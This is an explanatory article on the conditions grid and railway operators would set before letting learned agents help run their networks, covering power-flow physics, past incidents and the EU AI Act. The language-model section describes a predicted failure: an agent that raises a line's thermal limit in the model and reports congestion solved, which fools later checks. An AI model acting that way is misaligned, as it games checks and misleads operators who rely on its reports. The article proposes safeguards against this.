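# What grid and railway operators need before letting learned agents control their networks

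## How grids and railways are run, and what a learned agent would do

A transmission system operator is the company that runs a high-voltage grid in real time and is responsible for its security. A railway's infrastructure manager runs the tracks and signalling and decides which train may go where. Both have control rooms where staff monitor a large network, spot developing problems and choose a response from a very large number of possible switchings or reroutings. Researchers have trained software, called learned agents, to make the same choices. A learned agent chooses actions by a rule it acquired through training, mostly in a simulator, whereas engineers write the rules of conventional control software by hand. Whether an operator should let a learned agent take part in live operation depends on what the staff do now, which physical limits they work within and what happens when somebody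 makes a bad choice.

### Running a grid

In a grid control room, an energy management system collects measurements from the substations. Some are always missing or wrong, so the system uses them to estimate the current state of the whole grid. It also sends commands to circuit breakers and transformers. The staff must always meet three constraints, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Each line must stay below its thermal limit, because a line that carries too much power heats up, sags towards the ground and can damage equipment. Voltage must stay within a safe range, and generation must match consumption.

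Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which swings back and forth between pieces of equipment and does no net work. Voltage sags when a region has too little reactive power and climbs when it has too much. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity on 28 April 2025 after voltage climbed rapidly in this way and generators disconnected in a cascade. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, an expert panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage and reactive power control. ECO News, in *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026), described it as the first blackout caused by overvoltage.

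Operators cannot choose which line power takes, because it spreads over every available path. In a made-up grid, three substations, A, B and C, form a triangle joined by three electrically identical lines. A power station at A produces 300 MW, B consumes 200 MW and C consumes 100 MW. Power from A can reach B or C directly or through the third substation. The indirect path is twice as long, so it carries one third of each transfer and the direct line carries two thirds. In total, A–B carries 167 MW, A–C carries 133 MW, and 33 MW flows from C to B.

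This sum is a small power-flow calculation, which works out the flow on every line from what each substation produces and consumes. It uses the DC approximation. On a line with negligible resistance, the power transferred is *V*₁*V*₂ sin(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)/*x*, where *V* is the voltage at each end, *θ* the phase angle of that voltage and *x* the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The approximation sets both voltages to their nominal value of 1 and replaces the sine of the small angle difference with the angle itself, which leaves (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)/*x*. This formula is linear, so a computer can run many variants quickly, but it leaves out reactive power and voltage limits, as van der Sar and colleagues note. A full AC calculation includes them. It solves nonlinear equations for active and reactive power together, usually by repeatedly correcting a first guess, which takes longer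 and can fail to reach an answer. An agent trained and tested only on DC calculations could therefore pass all its tests and still drive the voltage out of range.

If A–B has a thermal limit of 220 MW and A–C a limit of 120 MW, A–C is overloaded, and the operator has two kinds of remedy. Redispatch means ordering power plants to change their output, which costs money. If a plant at C produces 20 MW more and the plant at A 20 MW less, the flow on A–C falls to its limit. A topology action changes how lines and substations connect. Opening the line between B and C leaves 200 MW on A–B and 100 MW on A–C, both within limits, at almost no cost. Operators can also split a substation by moving some of its connections from one busbar (the conductor to which lines, generators and loads attach) to another, so that one electrical node becomes two.

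Opening B–C as a remedy leaves B connected by a single line, A–B. Grid operators plan for the loss of such a line through N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element on a defined list. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which sets the operating rules for transmission grids in the EU, calls this the "contingency list" and requires each operator to simulate its entries at least once every 15 minutes. The grid is in the normal state if it passes. It is in the alert state if it is within limits now but at least one listed loss would break them even after remedial action, and in the emergency state if it already violates a limit. The triangle fails whether B–C is open or closed, because losing A–B would black out B if B–C is open and push all 300 MW through A–C if it is closed.

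Real operators may let a line exceed its permanent rating for a short time after a loss, provided that staff have prepared a remedy they can carry out before that time runs out. They also have to weigh the remedy's own risks, and the European Commission lists failures or short circuits from topology changes among those to consider.

### Running a railway

Railways separate deciding which train goes first from checking that a movement is safe. The dispatcher watches the trains in a region, compares them with the timetable and decides what to do about the late ones, using a traffic management system to reorder and reroute trains on screen. The signaller sets routes by requesting that switches move and signals clear for a particular train. Some railways give both jobs to one person, and software can send routine route requests. All route requests go to the interlocking, a safety system that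 rejects any route conflicting with another train or an unlocked switch, and the traffic management system cannot override it.

An agent that reorders trains would also work above the interlocking. As long as the interlocking works, a bad decision would delay trains but not cause a collision. Grids have no equivalent safeguard. Substation interlocks block some dangerous switching operations, and protection relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, but neither checks beforehand whether a permitted operation will leave the grid N-1 secure. Staff have to check that using contingency analysis.

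A junction gives the clearest example of how one late train delays others. A fast train is due there at 10:00 and a regional train at 10:03, and beyond it they share a stretch of track with nowhere to overtake. The fast train needs 12 minutes for the stretch and the regional train 20, and the two must stay three minutes apart. Suppose the fast train is five minutes late. If the dispatcher holds the regional train for it, both leave the stretch five minutes late, a total delay of ten minutes. If the regional train goes first, it stays on time, but the fast train has to follow it and leaves the stretch 14 minutes late. Holding the regional train causes less total delay as long as the fast train is less than seven minutes late. If the fast train is ten minutes late, holding causes a total delay of 20 minutes, while letting the regional train go first still causes 14.

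That calculation leaves out the trains behind, the passengers changing trains and the platform that a late arrival will occupy just when another train needs it. Dispatchers can alter a train's speed, order, route or platform, but each change produces new conflicts elsewhere. *Graph learning-assisted logic-based Benders decomposition for distributionally robust in-station train rescheduling* (2026) compares three algorithms for handling a closure inside a station. With identical timetables, disturbances and computing budgets, the best algorithm left an average of 61 train-minutes of delay, while the other two left 73 and 76. It did better partly by stopping delays from spreading between trains that used the same tracks in succession. Trains can also deadlock, for instance when two meet head-on on a single track and each occupies the section the other needs. The interlocking prevents a collision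 but cannot resolve the deadlock.

### Why operators are interested

Wind and solar output changes with the weather, so power flows vary more and operators can rely less on experience to predict them. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that Dutch electricity consumption will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033 while the share of controllable generation falls by roughly 40%. Congestion is already expensive. Transmission system operators in the EU spent €4.3 billion on remedial actions against it in 2024, according to *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management*, a report by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. Topology actions cost very little by comparison, but operators underuse them.

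One reason is the number of combinations. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) counts 405 possible switching actions on a test grid of only 14 substations, or 203 without duplicates. Even with 203 actions, there are more than eight million possible sequences of three. A test grid with 36 substations has about 65,000 possible actions at each step. Nobody can examine these by hand, and conventional optimisation methods struggle because the problem mixes on-off choices with nonlinear physics.

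The case for learned agents on railways rests on the density of the network and its traffic. *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from a research project that includes grid and railway companies, describes a Swiss network with more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals. The national railway, SBB, plans 30% more capacity on it by 2040. In Germany, over 40,000 trains run each day. *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System*, a page from Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digitalising the railway, describes planning and dispatching there as largely manual and close to their limits. The programme is developing an automated replacement, so it has an interest in describing them that way. If ten trains each reach a switch with three options, their routes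 can be combined in 59,049 ways.

A trained agent does most of its computing in advance, so it can propose an action quickly and leave staff more time to check it. This speed is the attraction, but it does not establish that learned agents outperform the alternatives. Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes SBB staff and is building such agents, acknowledge in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* that earlier agents often did worse than conventional optimisation and struggled in dense traffic.

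### Reinforcement learning, in one grid decision and one train decision

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent reads the state, meaning the measurements that describe the network, and picks an action. It receives a reward, a number calculated from what happens next using a formula its designers chose. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ*, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the total covers many steps, the policy can favour an action that brings a low reward now if it leads to high enough rewards an hour later.

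One common way for an agent to learn is to estimate how much reward each state leads to and correct the estimate after every step. Say the agent values its present state at 10. It acts, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state that it values at 12. With *γ* at 0.9, the step suggests that the first state was worth 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way there, to 10.18. Training repeats this correction an enormous number of times and takes place in a simulator because the agent makes many mistakes as it learns. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) distinguishes two parts of an agent, the policy and the learning algorithm that updates it. The distinction matters to operators because they can freeze the policy after training and test exactly what they will run, whereas an agent that keeps learning in service is no longer the one they tested.

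In the triangle example, A–C is loaded to 111% of its limit and A–B to 76%. Those percentages are the state. If the agent does nothing, the simulator disconnects A–C once the overload has lasted too long. All 300 MW then moves to A–B, which also fails, and the episode ends in a blackout. If the agent opens B–C, the loadings become 83% and 91% and the grid survives. If the agent gets a reward for each step the grid survives, then after enough episodes its policy will open B–C whenever this pattern occurs.

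Zetto and colleagues trained agents in much this way. Their agent stays passive until a line reaches 98% of its limit, then searches through simulated sequences of actions before choosing one. Rewarding only survival worked better than more elaborate rewards, and agents given only line loadings learned fastest. The best version kept the 14-substation grid running for 98% of a four-week period on average, against 10.5% for doing nothing. But survival in the simulator is a weaker standard than control rooms use. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that the basic rules of this research environment do not require N-1 security, and the simulator handles voltage and the balance of generation and load itself. Under these rules, the agent in the triangle would receive its full reward even if it left B on a single line.

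Castagna and colleagues make each train an agent. Before departure, the agent chooses whether to enter the network or wait, based partly on how full the network is, how much time remains, and how far the train's likely path overlaps with those of trains already running. Once under way, it decides at switches whether to follow its planned path, deviate or stop, based on the distance and any deadlock along each branch and on what the next train ahead observes. At the junction described earlier, the regional train's agent would choose between going and stopping. The choice it learns to make depends on the objective. The researchers put getting trains to their destinations without deadlock first and total delay second, so a railway that cares mostly about punctuality would have to train its agents with a different objective.

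An operator might consider a learned agent for three tasks: relieving congestion, rescheduling trains and controlling voltage. Driving a train by camera is a different problem, in which software has to recognise obstacles on the track, and only some of its methods for arguing that a system is safe carry over to dispatching. In voltage control, the state consists of voltages and reactive power flows across the grid, and the actions are to change transformer settings, switch capacitors and reactors in or out, or ask power plants for a different voltage or reactive output. The reward would penalise any voltage outside its range. Training needs AC calculations throughout because the DC approximation treats voltage as constant. An overloaded line often leaves a person minutes to read a proposal and reject it, but a fast voltage rise may not.

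## Deciding what the agent may do and what can stop it

Before connecting a learned agent to anything, an operator has to write down the agent's task, the actions it may take, how far ahead it plans, which part of the network it covers, when it must hand control back and how much it may do without asking staff. Together these conditions form the operating envelope. Makers of self-driving cars have a similar concept, the operational design domain, meaning the roads and weather a car is built for. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the ISO 21448 standard as requiring the developer to define this domain, detect when the system has left it and then trigger a safe fallback.

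The fallback is harder to provide on a grid. A car can pull over, and trains can usually stop and wait, but power keeps flowing and an overloaded line keeps heating up while staff work out what is happening. An agent that stops acting may therefore leave staff with an emergency.

### Writing the job description

The table gives two made-up examples.

| | Grid congestion agent | Railway dispatching agent |
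|---|---|---|
| Task | Relieve overloaded lines by topology actions | Reorder and reroute trains after a delay |
| Permitted actions | 40 listed switching actions at six substations | Order of trains at eight junctions, choice among approved platforms |
| Excluded | Lines to neighbouring grids, thermal limits, relay settings | Speed restrictions, any override of the interlocking |
| Time horizon | Next two hours | Next 45 minutes |
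| Area | Acts in one region, reads data from adjoining grids too | Acts on one line, reads data on trains approaching it |
| Hands back control when | Key measurements are missing, no listed action helps, or time for redispatch is running out | The signalling restarts, staff switch to spoken instructions, or trains block each other |
| Authority | Approval of each action | Advice |

An operator can list the permitted actions one by one because a trained policy only selects from the set its designers gave it. The operator can also enforce the list outside the agent, for example by giving the agent's account in the energy management system rights to certain breakers and no others. A fault in the agent then cannot let it operate any other breaker. The agent could still open a permitted breaker at a bad moment, and most of the testing has to address that risk.

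### From advice to closed-loop control

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes three arrangements: a person must approve high-impact actions before they go ahead, a person supervises a system that acts by itself and interrupts it if necessary, or the system runs within preset limits without routine human involvement. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may do so, a distinction that such scales tend to blur. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) defines each level of automation by the actions available to the system.

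Operators should therefore set the agent's authority separately for each kind of action. A voltage agent might switch capacitors by itself, need approval to change a transformer setting, and only advise on whether to ask a power plant for more reactive power.

Advisory mode is the strongest option at the start. The agent proposes an action and a person decides whether to carry it out, so a bad proposal wastes only reading time if somebody spots it. TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, already has a tool at this level called GridOptions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision support tools in a grid control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers staff several plans against congestion, with the pros and cons of each. Comparing options is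 meant to make staff less likely to accept or reject the software's advice blindly. GridOptions finds its plans by an optimisation method, so it is a precedent for the level of authority but provides little evidence about the performance of trained policies. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include TenneT staff, want the tool to be shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries a more advanced mode.

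When a person must approve each action, the software carries out the command but the person can veto it first. This saves time and avoids typing errors, but it works only if staff can keep up. Suppose an agent makes a proposal every five minutes for each of three regions, and a single dispatcher needs two minutes to check each proposal. The dispatcher would need six minutes to check every five minutes' worth of proposals, and so would either let some lapse or approve them unread. If proposals are approved unread, the operator has closed-loop control without having decided on it. The railway agents that Castagna and colleagues trained make a decision at every switch, so a railway would have to bundle their choices into a plan before anybody could approve them.

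Closed-loop control makes sense where staff have too little time, or too many small decisions, to give meaningful approval. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose *A-CPES*, a framework for AI agents in energy systems, with three criteria for how closely people should be involved: how much information from different sources the decision needs, how hard an error is to reverse and how long a person has to react. They would let software act inside an envelope for automatic voltage control and storage scheduling, where decisions are needed within seconds to minutes. They would keep it out of protection, which works within milliseconds to seconds and must be fully predictable. For intraday dispatch they prefer approval at checkpoints, partly because when no solution satisfies every limit, there is a question of who has the authority to relax one. Nobody has tested the framework in operation,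 but its criteria are sensible and would suit trained policies as well as the language-model agents it covers.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* adds that higher autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time, and where they keep the high-consequence decisions. The law may rule out some levels of autonomy altogether. Research has so far produced little evidence for the higher levels. The European project behind Leyli-abadi's framework includes trustworthy full AI-based control among its three levels, but the progress that CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports for the year to September 2025 consists of methods, evaluation protocols and simulated environments.

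### What can go wrong, and what would stop it

An operator can run a short hazard analysis by working out, for each permitted command, what happens if the agent issues it wrongly, late, out of order, based on false data, or not at all. The answers differ between grids and railways mainly because of railway interlocking.

On a railway, the interlocking prevents conflicting routes, so the worst outcome a dispatching agent's mistakes would ordinarily cause is that trains block each other until nothing moves. This is less serious than a collision, but it can indirectly create safety risks even when the interlocking works correctly. Passengers stuck for hours on a hot day may fall ill or climb out onto the track. To untangle the trains, staff may have to reverse some of them or authorise other unusual movements, which depend more on people following procedures correctly.

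Usually, no such refusal stops a grid agent from opening the wrong breaker. If the agent fails to act, an overloaded line may trip, and its power then shifts to the remaining lines.

The order of switching operations also matters. Splitting a substation may count as one action in a simulator, but in the field it can take several breaker operations, and the grid might exceed a limit partway through even though the final arrangement is secure. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a problem for language-model agents but not for trained policies, because a policy decides at every time step. That holds only if the training simulator models each breaker operation as a separate step. Otherwise the operator has to list safe switching sequences, not just safe end states.

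If two agents make equally good decisions, a railway therefore has a better case for letting one reorder trains in closed loop than a grid operator has for letting the other switch lines. The railway's case depends on the interlocking being in use and checking for the danger in question.

### Landesbergen, 4 November 2006

Grid protection is meant to protect equipment, but in 2006 it helped to break up the European grid. The events are described in the *Final Report* of UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe. On the evening of 4 November, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a double-circuit 380 kV line so that a ship could travel down the river Ems from its shipyard to the North Sea. The operators had planned the outage for the early hours of 5 November. The shipyard asked to bring it forward by three hours, but E.ON Netz told its neighbours, RWE TSO and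 TenneT, only at 19:00 that evening. Both found that their own grids would cope. Staff at E.ON Netz assumed, without calculating it, that theirs would be N-1 secure.

Switching off the line pushed more than 600 MW onto another one, between the E.ON Netz substation at Landesbergen and the RWE TSO substation at Wehrendorf. The relay at Landesbergen was set to disconnect that second line at 3,000 A, but the relay at Wehrendorf was set to disconnect it at 2,100 A. E.ON Netz said that its dispatchers had not known the Wehrendorf setting, while RWE TSO said that it had supplied the figure years before.

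After 22:00 the flow rose further because of fairly ordinary changes in generation and cross-border trade. It passed RWE TSO's warning level of 1,795 A, and at 22:08 RWE TSO called E.ON Netz to ask for urgent action. The E.ON Netz dispatchers decided to couple two busbars at Landesbergen. They expected this to lower the current by about 80 A, but again they ran no power-flow calculation. In UCTE's later simulations, the coupling raised the current by 67 A.

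They coupled the busbars at 22:10:11. The Wehrendorf relay disconnected the line, its power moved to other lines, and relays disconnected those as well. Within 17 seconds, the grid had split into three areas. More than 15 million households lost power. Automatically disconnecting customers and using reserve generation then restored the frequency in the areas that were short of power. A grid therefore does have some automatic defence of the whole system, but part of that defence involves cutting off customers' power.

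UCTE names the breach of N-1 security and poor coordination between operators as the main causes of the disturbance. It does not count the coupling as a cause, because the grid was already insecure. In its simulations, the loss of either of two other lines at 21:40 would have pushed the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line past 2,100 A. An agent that took over at 22:08 would have had hardly any margin to work with, and might well have done no better than the dispatchers.

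In the incident, the dispatchers chose an action from experience and got the direction of its effect wrong. A trained policy also chooses from experience and can make the same mistake. No topology action, whether proposed by a person or the agent, should go ahead until separate software has calculated its effect on current data, including the N-1 cases. E.ON Netz had no automatic tool for this in its control room system. The regular contingency simulations that EU rules now require still do not cover a switching action that somebody is about to take.

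The agent also needs the right limits. The line's thermal limit was 2,000 A. With the 98% threshold that Zetto and colleagues used, an agent would have done nothing in response to RWE TSO's warning and would have started looking for a remedy at 1,960 A, only 140 A below the setting that disconnected the line. For each line, the envelope has to use the strictest limit at either end, including a neighbouring operator's settings, and the agent has to start looking for a remedy well before the current reaches that limit.

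An agent also needs data from a wider area than the one it is allowed to control. RWE TSO ran a contingency analysis but missed the danger because it left out possible outages inside the E.ON Netz grid. If an action would noticeably change the flow on a line to a neighbouring grid, the operator should require the neighbour's agreement first, which in practice rules out closed-loop control for that action.

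An agent must hand over to staff while there is still time for redispatch. German rules told dispatchers to try topology changes before paying for redispatch. E.ON Netz saw no immediate need for redispatch until 22:07, and after that it would have taken too long. An agent that may only switch lines could run out of time in the same way, by trying one topology change after another. If a line is forecast to reach its limit in 40 minutes, redispatch takes 20 minutes and staff need ten to understand the situation, the agent has ten minutes to find a remedy before it must hand over.

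An operator also cannot rely on reversing a mistake. Once the grid had split, staff could not simply close the lines again, because the separated areas ran at different frequencies. They began trying to rejoin the western and north-eastern areas at 22:34, but several connections tripped within seconds, and they did not succeed until 22:47.

### The Cambrian line, October 2017

An interlocking checks routes, but it does not check whether a train has received the correct speed limit. In October 2017, trains on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales ran without the correct limits, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigators.

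The line has no signals beside the track. A computer in the control centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, which appear on a screen in the cab. Seven temporary speed restrictions were in force, all of them to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. Late on 19 October the computer restarted automatically, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary restrictions from its memory, so a separate server had to send them again. The server software responsible for sending them had failed, probably because of a corrupted database.

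The designers had foreseen that this server might produce errors. It met only level 2 on a four-level scale of safety integrity, whereas the signalling had to reach level 4, the strictest. They therefore required signallers to compare the restrictions on a display with a printed list before letting trains run again. But the software that had failed also supplied the display, which kept showing the old data, with all seven restrictions marked as active. The button for releasing the trains became available as usual, and the signallers' check passed.

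Three trains ran over the line the next morning without any driver reporting a problem. The driver of the fourth train reported one after passing through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt.

A dispatching agent should be able to read speed restrictions but not enter, change or remove them. With that limit, it could not have caused this failure. It should also be unable to release trains after a restart, and a restart should suspend it until staff have confirmed the speed data independently. On the Cambrian line, staff eventually did this by running a test train slowly over the affected section while the driver watched his screen. The agent's predictions might help reveal such a fault. If a train covers a restricted section in much less time than the restriction allows, something is wrong with the data or the train, and the agent should alert staff and hand back control.

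The failed check also matters when a dispatcher must approve each action. A dispatcher who judges a proposal on a screen fed by the agent's own data is in the same position as the signallers. If the agent has the wrong location for a train, the screen will show that wrong location too, and the proposal will look reasonable. Approval adds protection only to the extent that the dispatcher sees information that reached the control room by a separate path.

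While technicians looked for the fault, signallers and drivers kept the service going with spoken and written instructions, which railways call degraded working. The interlocking does not check a spoken permission as it does a normal route request, so the main reason for trusting a dispatching agent with route decisions disappears. The same applies to manual overrides, such as when a signaller authorises a driver to pass a red signal because the equipment has failed. The agent should have no command that triggers an override. It should also stop advising on train movements during degraded working, because a tired signaller could turn its suggestion straight into a permission. It could still forecast delays for passengers.

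### Language-model agents

The agents discussed so far choose from a fixed list of actions. In 2026 researchers also proposed agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for grid studies. A grid study is a set of simulations that shows, for example, whether the network can do without a certain line next week. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) describe how their employer, the French transmission system operator RTE, has connected its simulation software to such agents. A user types a request and one agent draws up a plan. Once the user approves the plan, other agents run the simulations and summarise the results. In preliminary tests, including some on models of RTE's real grid, an agent loaded a network, defined the contingencies, ran an N-1 analysis and retrieved the results. Picault and Goubet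 have not yet published success rates.

These agents work on a model of the grid and send no commands to equipment, but they can still do harm if staff act on a wrong study. E.ON Netz relied on an assumption about N-1 security when it switched off its line, and a fluent but mistaken summary could lead staff to make the same kind of assumption.

RTE's software offers the agent 34 tools, far fewer than the 203 switching actions on the small test grid in Zetto's experiments, but each tool leaves more for the agent to decide. A switching action is fully specified, so an operator can simulate its effect in thousands of situations. A tool for modifying the network can apply to many different elements, with values that the agent chooses during use. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that such agents can also create new sequences of actions and change tactics while running. Zhang and colleagues similarly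 note that engineers can freeze a trained policy's weights and review its action space before use, whereas what a language-model agent does depends on what it has just read, what it remembers and which tools it has.

One of the failures they predict could occur in the triangle grid from the previous section, where line A–C carries 133 MW against a limit of 120 MW. Suppose an agent has to find a secure arrangement and cannot. If it may edit the network model, it could raise the limit to 135 MW and report the problem solved. A later check that uses the edited model would pass. A trained policy that broke the limit would be easier to catch, because the original limit would still be in the model. So far this failure has only been predicted, not observed in a control room.

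Picault and Goubet propose matching the tools to the user's role, so that control room staff cannot use the functions that let planners alter the structure of the network. They also propose requiring human validation of critical actions. An operator should go further and make thermal limits and the contingency list read-only for the agent. Before staff use any result, the operator should rerun it with the original limits in software that the agent cannot edit. Zhang and colleagues also want the operator to revalidate an agent's authority whenever its memory or tools change.

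They also argue that handing over only part of this work is ineffective because each part depends on the others. For instance, an agent that cannot carry out its plan leaves the switching sequence to staff. They give no experimental evidence for this claim. An agent that only prepared and ran studies, but did so reliably, would already save analysts a good deal of time without needing any authority over the live grid.

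## Finding out which laws and standards apply

Most of the rules for a learned agent depend on its task and the consequences of failure, so an operator can look them up only after writing down what the agent will do and what authority it will have. In Europe, the operator has to consult both the AI Act, which covers AI in every sector, and older grid and railway rules that weren't written with learned agents in mind. The AI Act lists electricity supply as a high-risk use but leaves railway products almost entirely to railway law. Grid operators will therefore do most of their legal work on the AI Act, while railway infrastructure managers will do most of theirs on the railway's own risk assessment procedure.

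### The AI Act's two routes to high risk

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A trained policy fits this definition whether it only advises staff or operates breakers itself.

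The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists uses. These include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure, but not in rail traffic. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements.

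Railway products fall under Section B of Annex I, through Directive 2016/797 on the interoperability of the rail system, so most of the Act's duties do not apply to them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, only the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and a group of closing articles apply. One of the closing articles requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the interoperability directive. Legislators therefore expect the requirements to reach railways eventually, but through railway law.

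People in the industry can easily miss this exemption. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the train and signalling manufacturer Alstom, counts many railway applications as high-risk and concludes that they are therefore subject to strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The high-risk classification may be right, but for products under Section B those duties do not follow directly from it.

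A dispatching agent may not fall under Section B at all. The interoperability directive treats traffic management as a functional subsystem, but aims its third-party verification at structural ones such as trackside signalling and rolling stock. An agent that works inside the traffic management system, above the interlocking, would then not meet the second condition for high-risk status. The infrastructure manager should confirm this with its national safety authority, although its duties under the AI Act are light either way. The classification matters much more for a grid operator.

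### Is a congestion optimiser a safety component?

The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component because the old one was too vague for companies to apply. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The European Parliament and Council also excluded systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

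The provider of an AI system decides its intended purpose and states it in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, including for in-house use. A transmission system operator that trains its own agent is therefore the provider, and writes the statement of purpose that helps to classify the agent. It might describe the agent as a way to reduce redispatch costs on a grid that staff have already secured, or as a way to bring overloaded lines back within their limits, which is much closer to a safety function.

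An agent designed to optimise a network can still qualify as a safety component because of what could happen if it fails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which cover the Annex I route but interpret the same definition, give an example from heating. Software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is efficiency. Software that optimises the heating schedule is not, because the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill. The guidelines require more than a theoretical possibility of harm, and they exclude purely financial loss and minor service degradation. An agent that can open breakers resembles the combustion software, since a wrong switching action can start a cascade that cuts power to hospitals and to people who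 depend on medical equipment at home.

*Critical Infrastructure*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act help desk, gives examples for electricity grids that are not fully consistent. The Commission classifies a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It excludes a system that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because the system merely enriches the operator's decision. Both descriptions could apply to the same software. The Commission also excludes a tool that warns the control room of a coming outage, reasoning that the tool does not act by itself and a false warning does not cause an outage.

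That argument applies only partly to an advisory topology tool. The tool does not act by itself, but staff who follow a wrong proposal may cause an outage, so a wrong proposal is worse than a false warning. The operator could reasonably defend either classification. The argument does not apply to an agent in closed-loop control, which its operator should treat as high-risk.

An operator could argue against that conclusion by citing a recital in the Act, which describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. The Commission uses the same idea in an example about bridges, where it compares a system for spotting overweight loads to an emergency button. On this reading, an agent that runs part of the grid would fall outside the definition. But the operator's duties would then get lighter as the grid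 depended more on the agent, so it would be unwise to rely on a court accepting the argument.

The guidelines do not settle these doubts. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes them as setting a narrow test for high-risk status in infrastructure, under which a system must meet several conditions at once. But the guidelines were drafted before the final text of the Omnibus, and the Commission's help-desk page still refers to them as a draft. A companion chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), adds that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. An operator that decides its tool is not high-risk should therefore keep a record of its reasoning and an analysis of how the tool can fail.

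A later change of use can also change the classification. If a grid operator buys an advisory tool that is not high-risk and then connects it to the breakers, the operator has changed the tool's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The original supplier normally has to hand over documentation, describe known failure modes and give technical access for testing. Under the Omnibus, the supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system. An operator that hopes to widen an agent's authority later should check for such a clause before buying.

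### What high-risk status requires, and when

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training and test data, write technical documentation, and build the system to keep logs. The provider must also give the user instructions, show that the system is accurate, robust and secure against attack, and have a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the agent in service. For electricity, the provider assesses its own conformity, since the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessor are biometric ones. The provider then registers the system with national authorities.

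The requirement for human oversight does not fit grids well. People must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state, but halting an agent does not make an overloaded grid safe. To fulfil the purpose of the requirement, the operator has to show that staff or conventional software can take over before the overload does damage.

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, but it is unclear whether a blackout that ends after six hours is irreversible. Such a blackout would still count if it killed or seriously harmed someone or badly damaged property.

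According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III, which covers electricity, to 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I to 2 August 2028. For rail, the final text keeps the interoperability directive in Section B, moves machinery there too, and adds the article on real-world testing.

The duties do not apply to a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A grid operator that installs an agent in November 2027 to avoid the duties could soon lose the exemption, because the agent will need retraining as the grid changes, and retraining may count as a significant change.

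The Act exempts research and testing before a system enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. For Annex III systems, a provider can run such a test for up to six months, extendable once by another six, under a plan that the authority has approved. People must be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. Shadow running easily meets that condition because nobody carries out the agent's decisions. A closed-loop trial on a live grid may not, since the operators at Landesbergen could not simply undo their switching once the grid had split.

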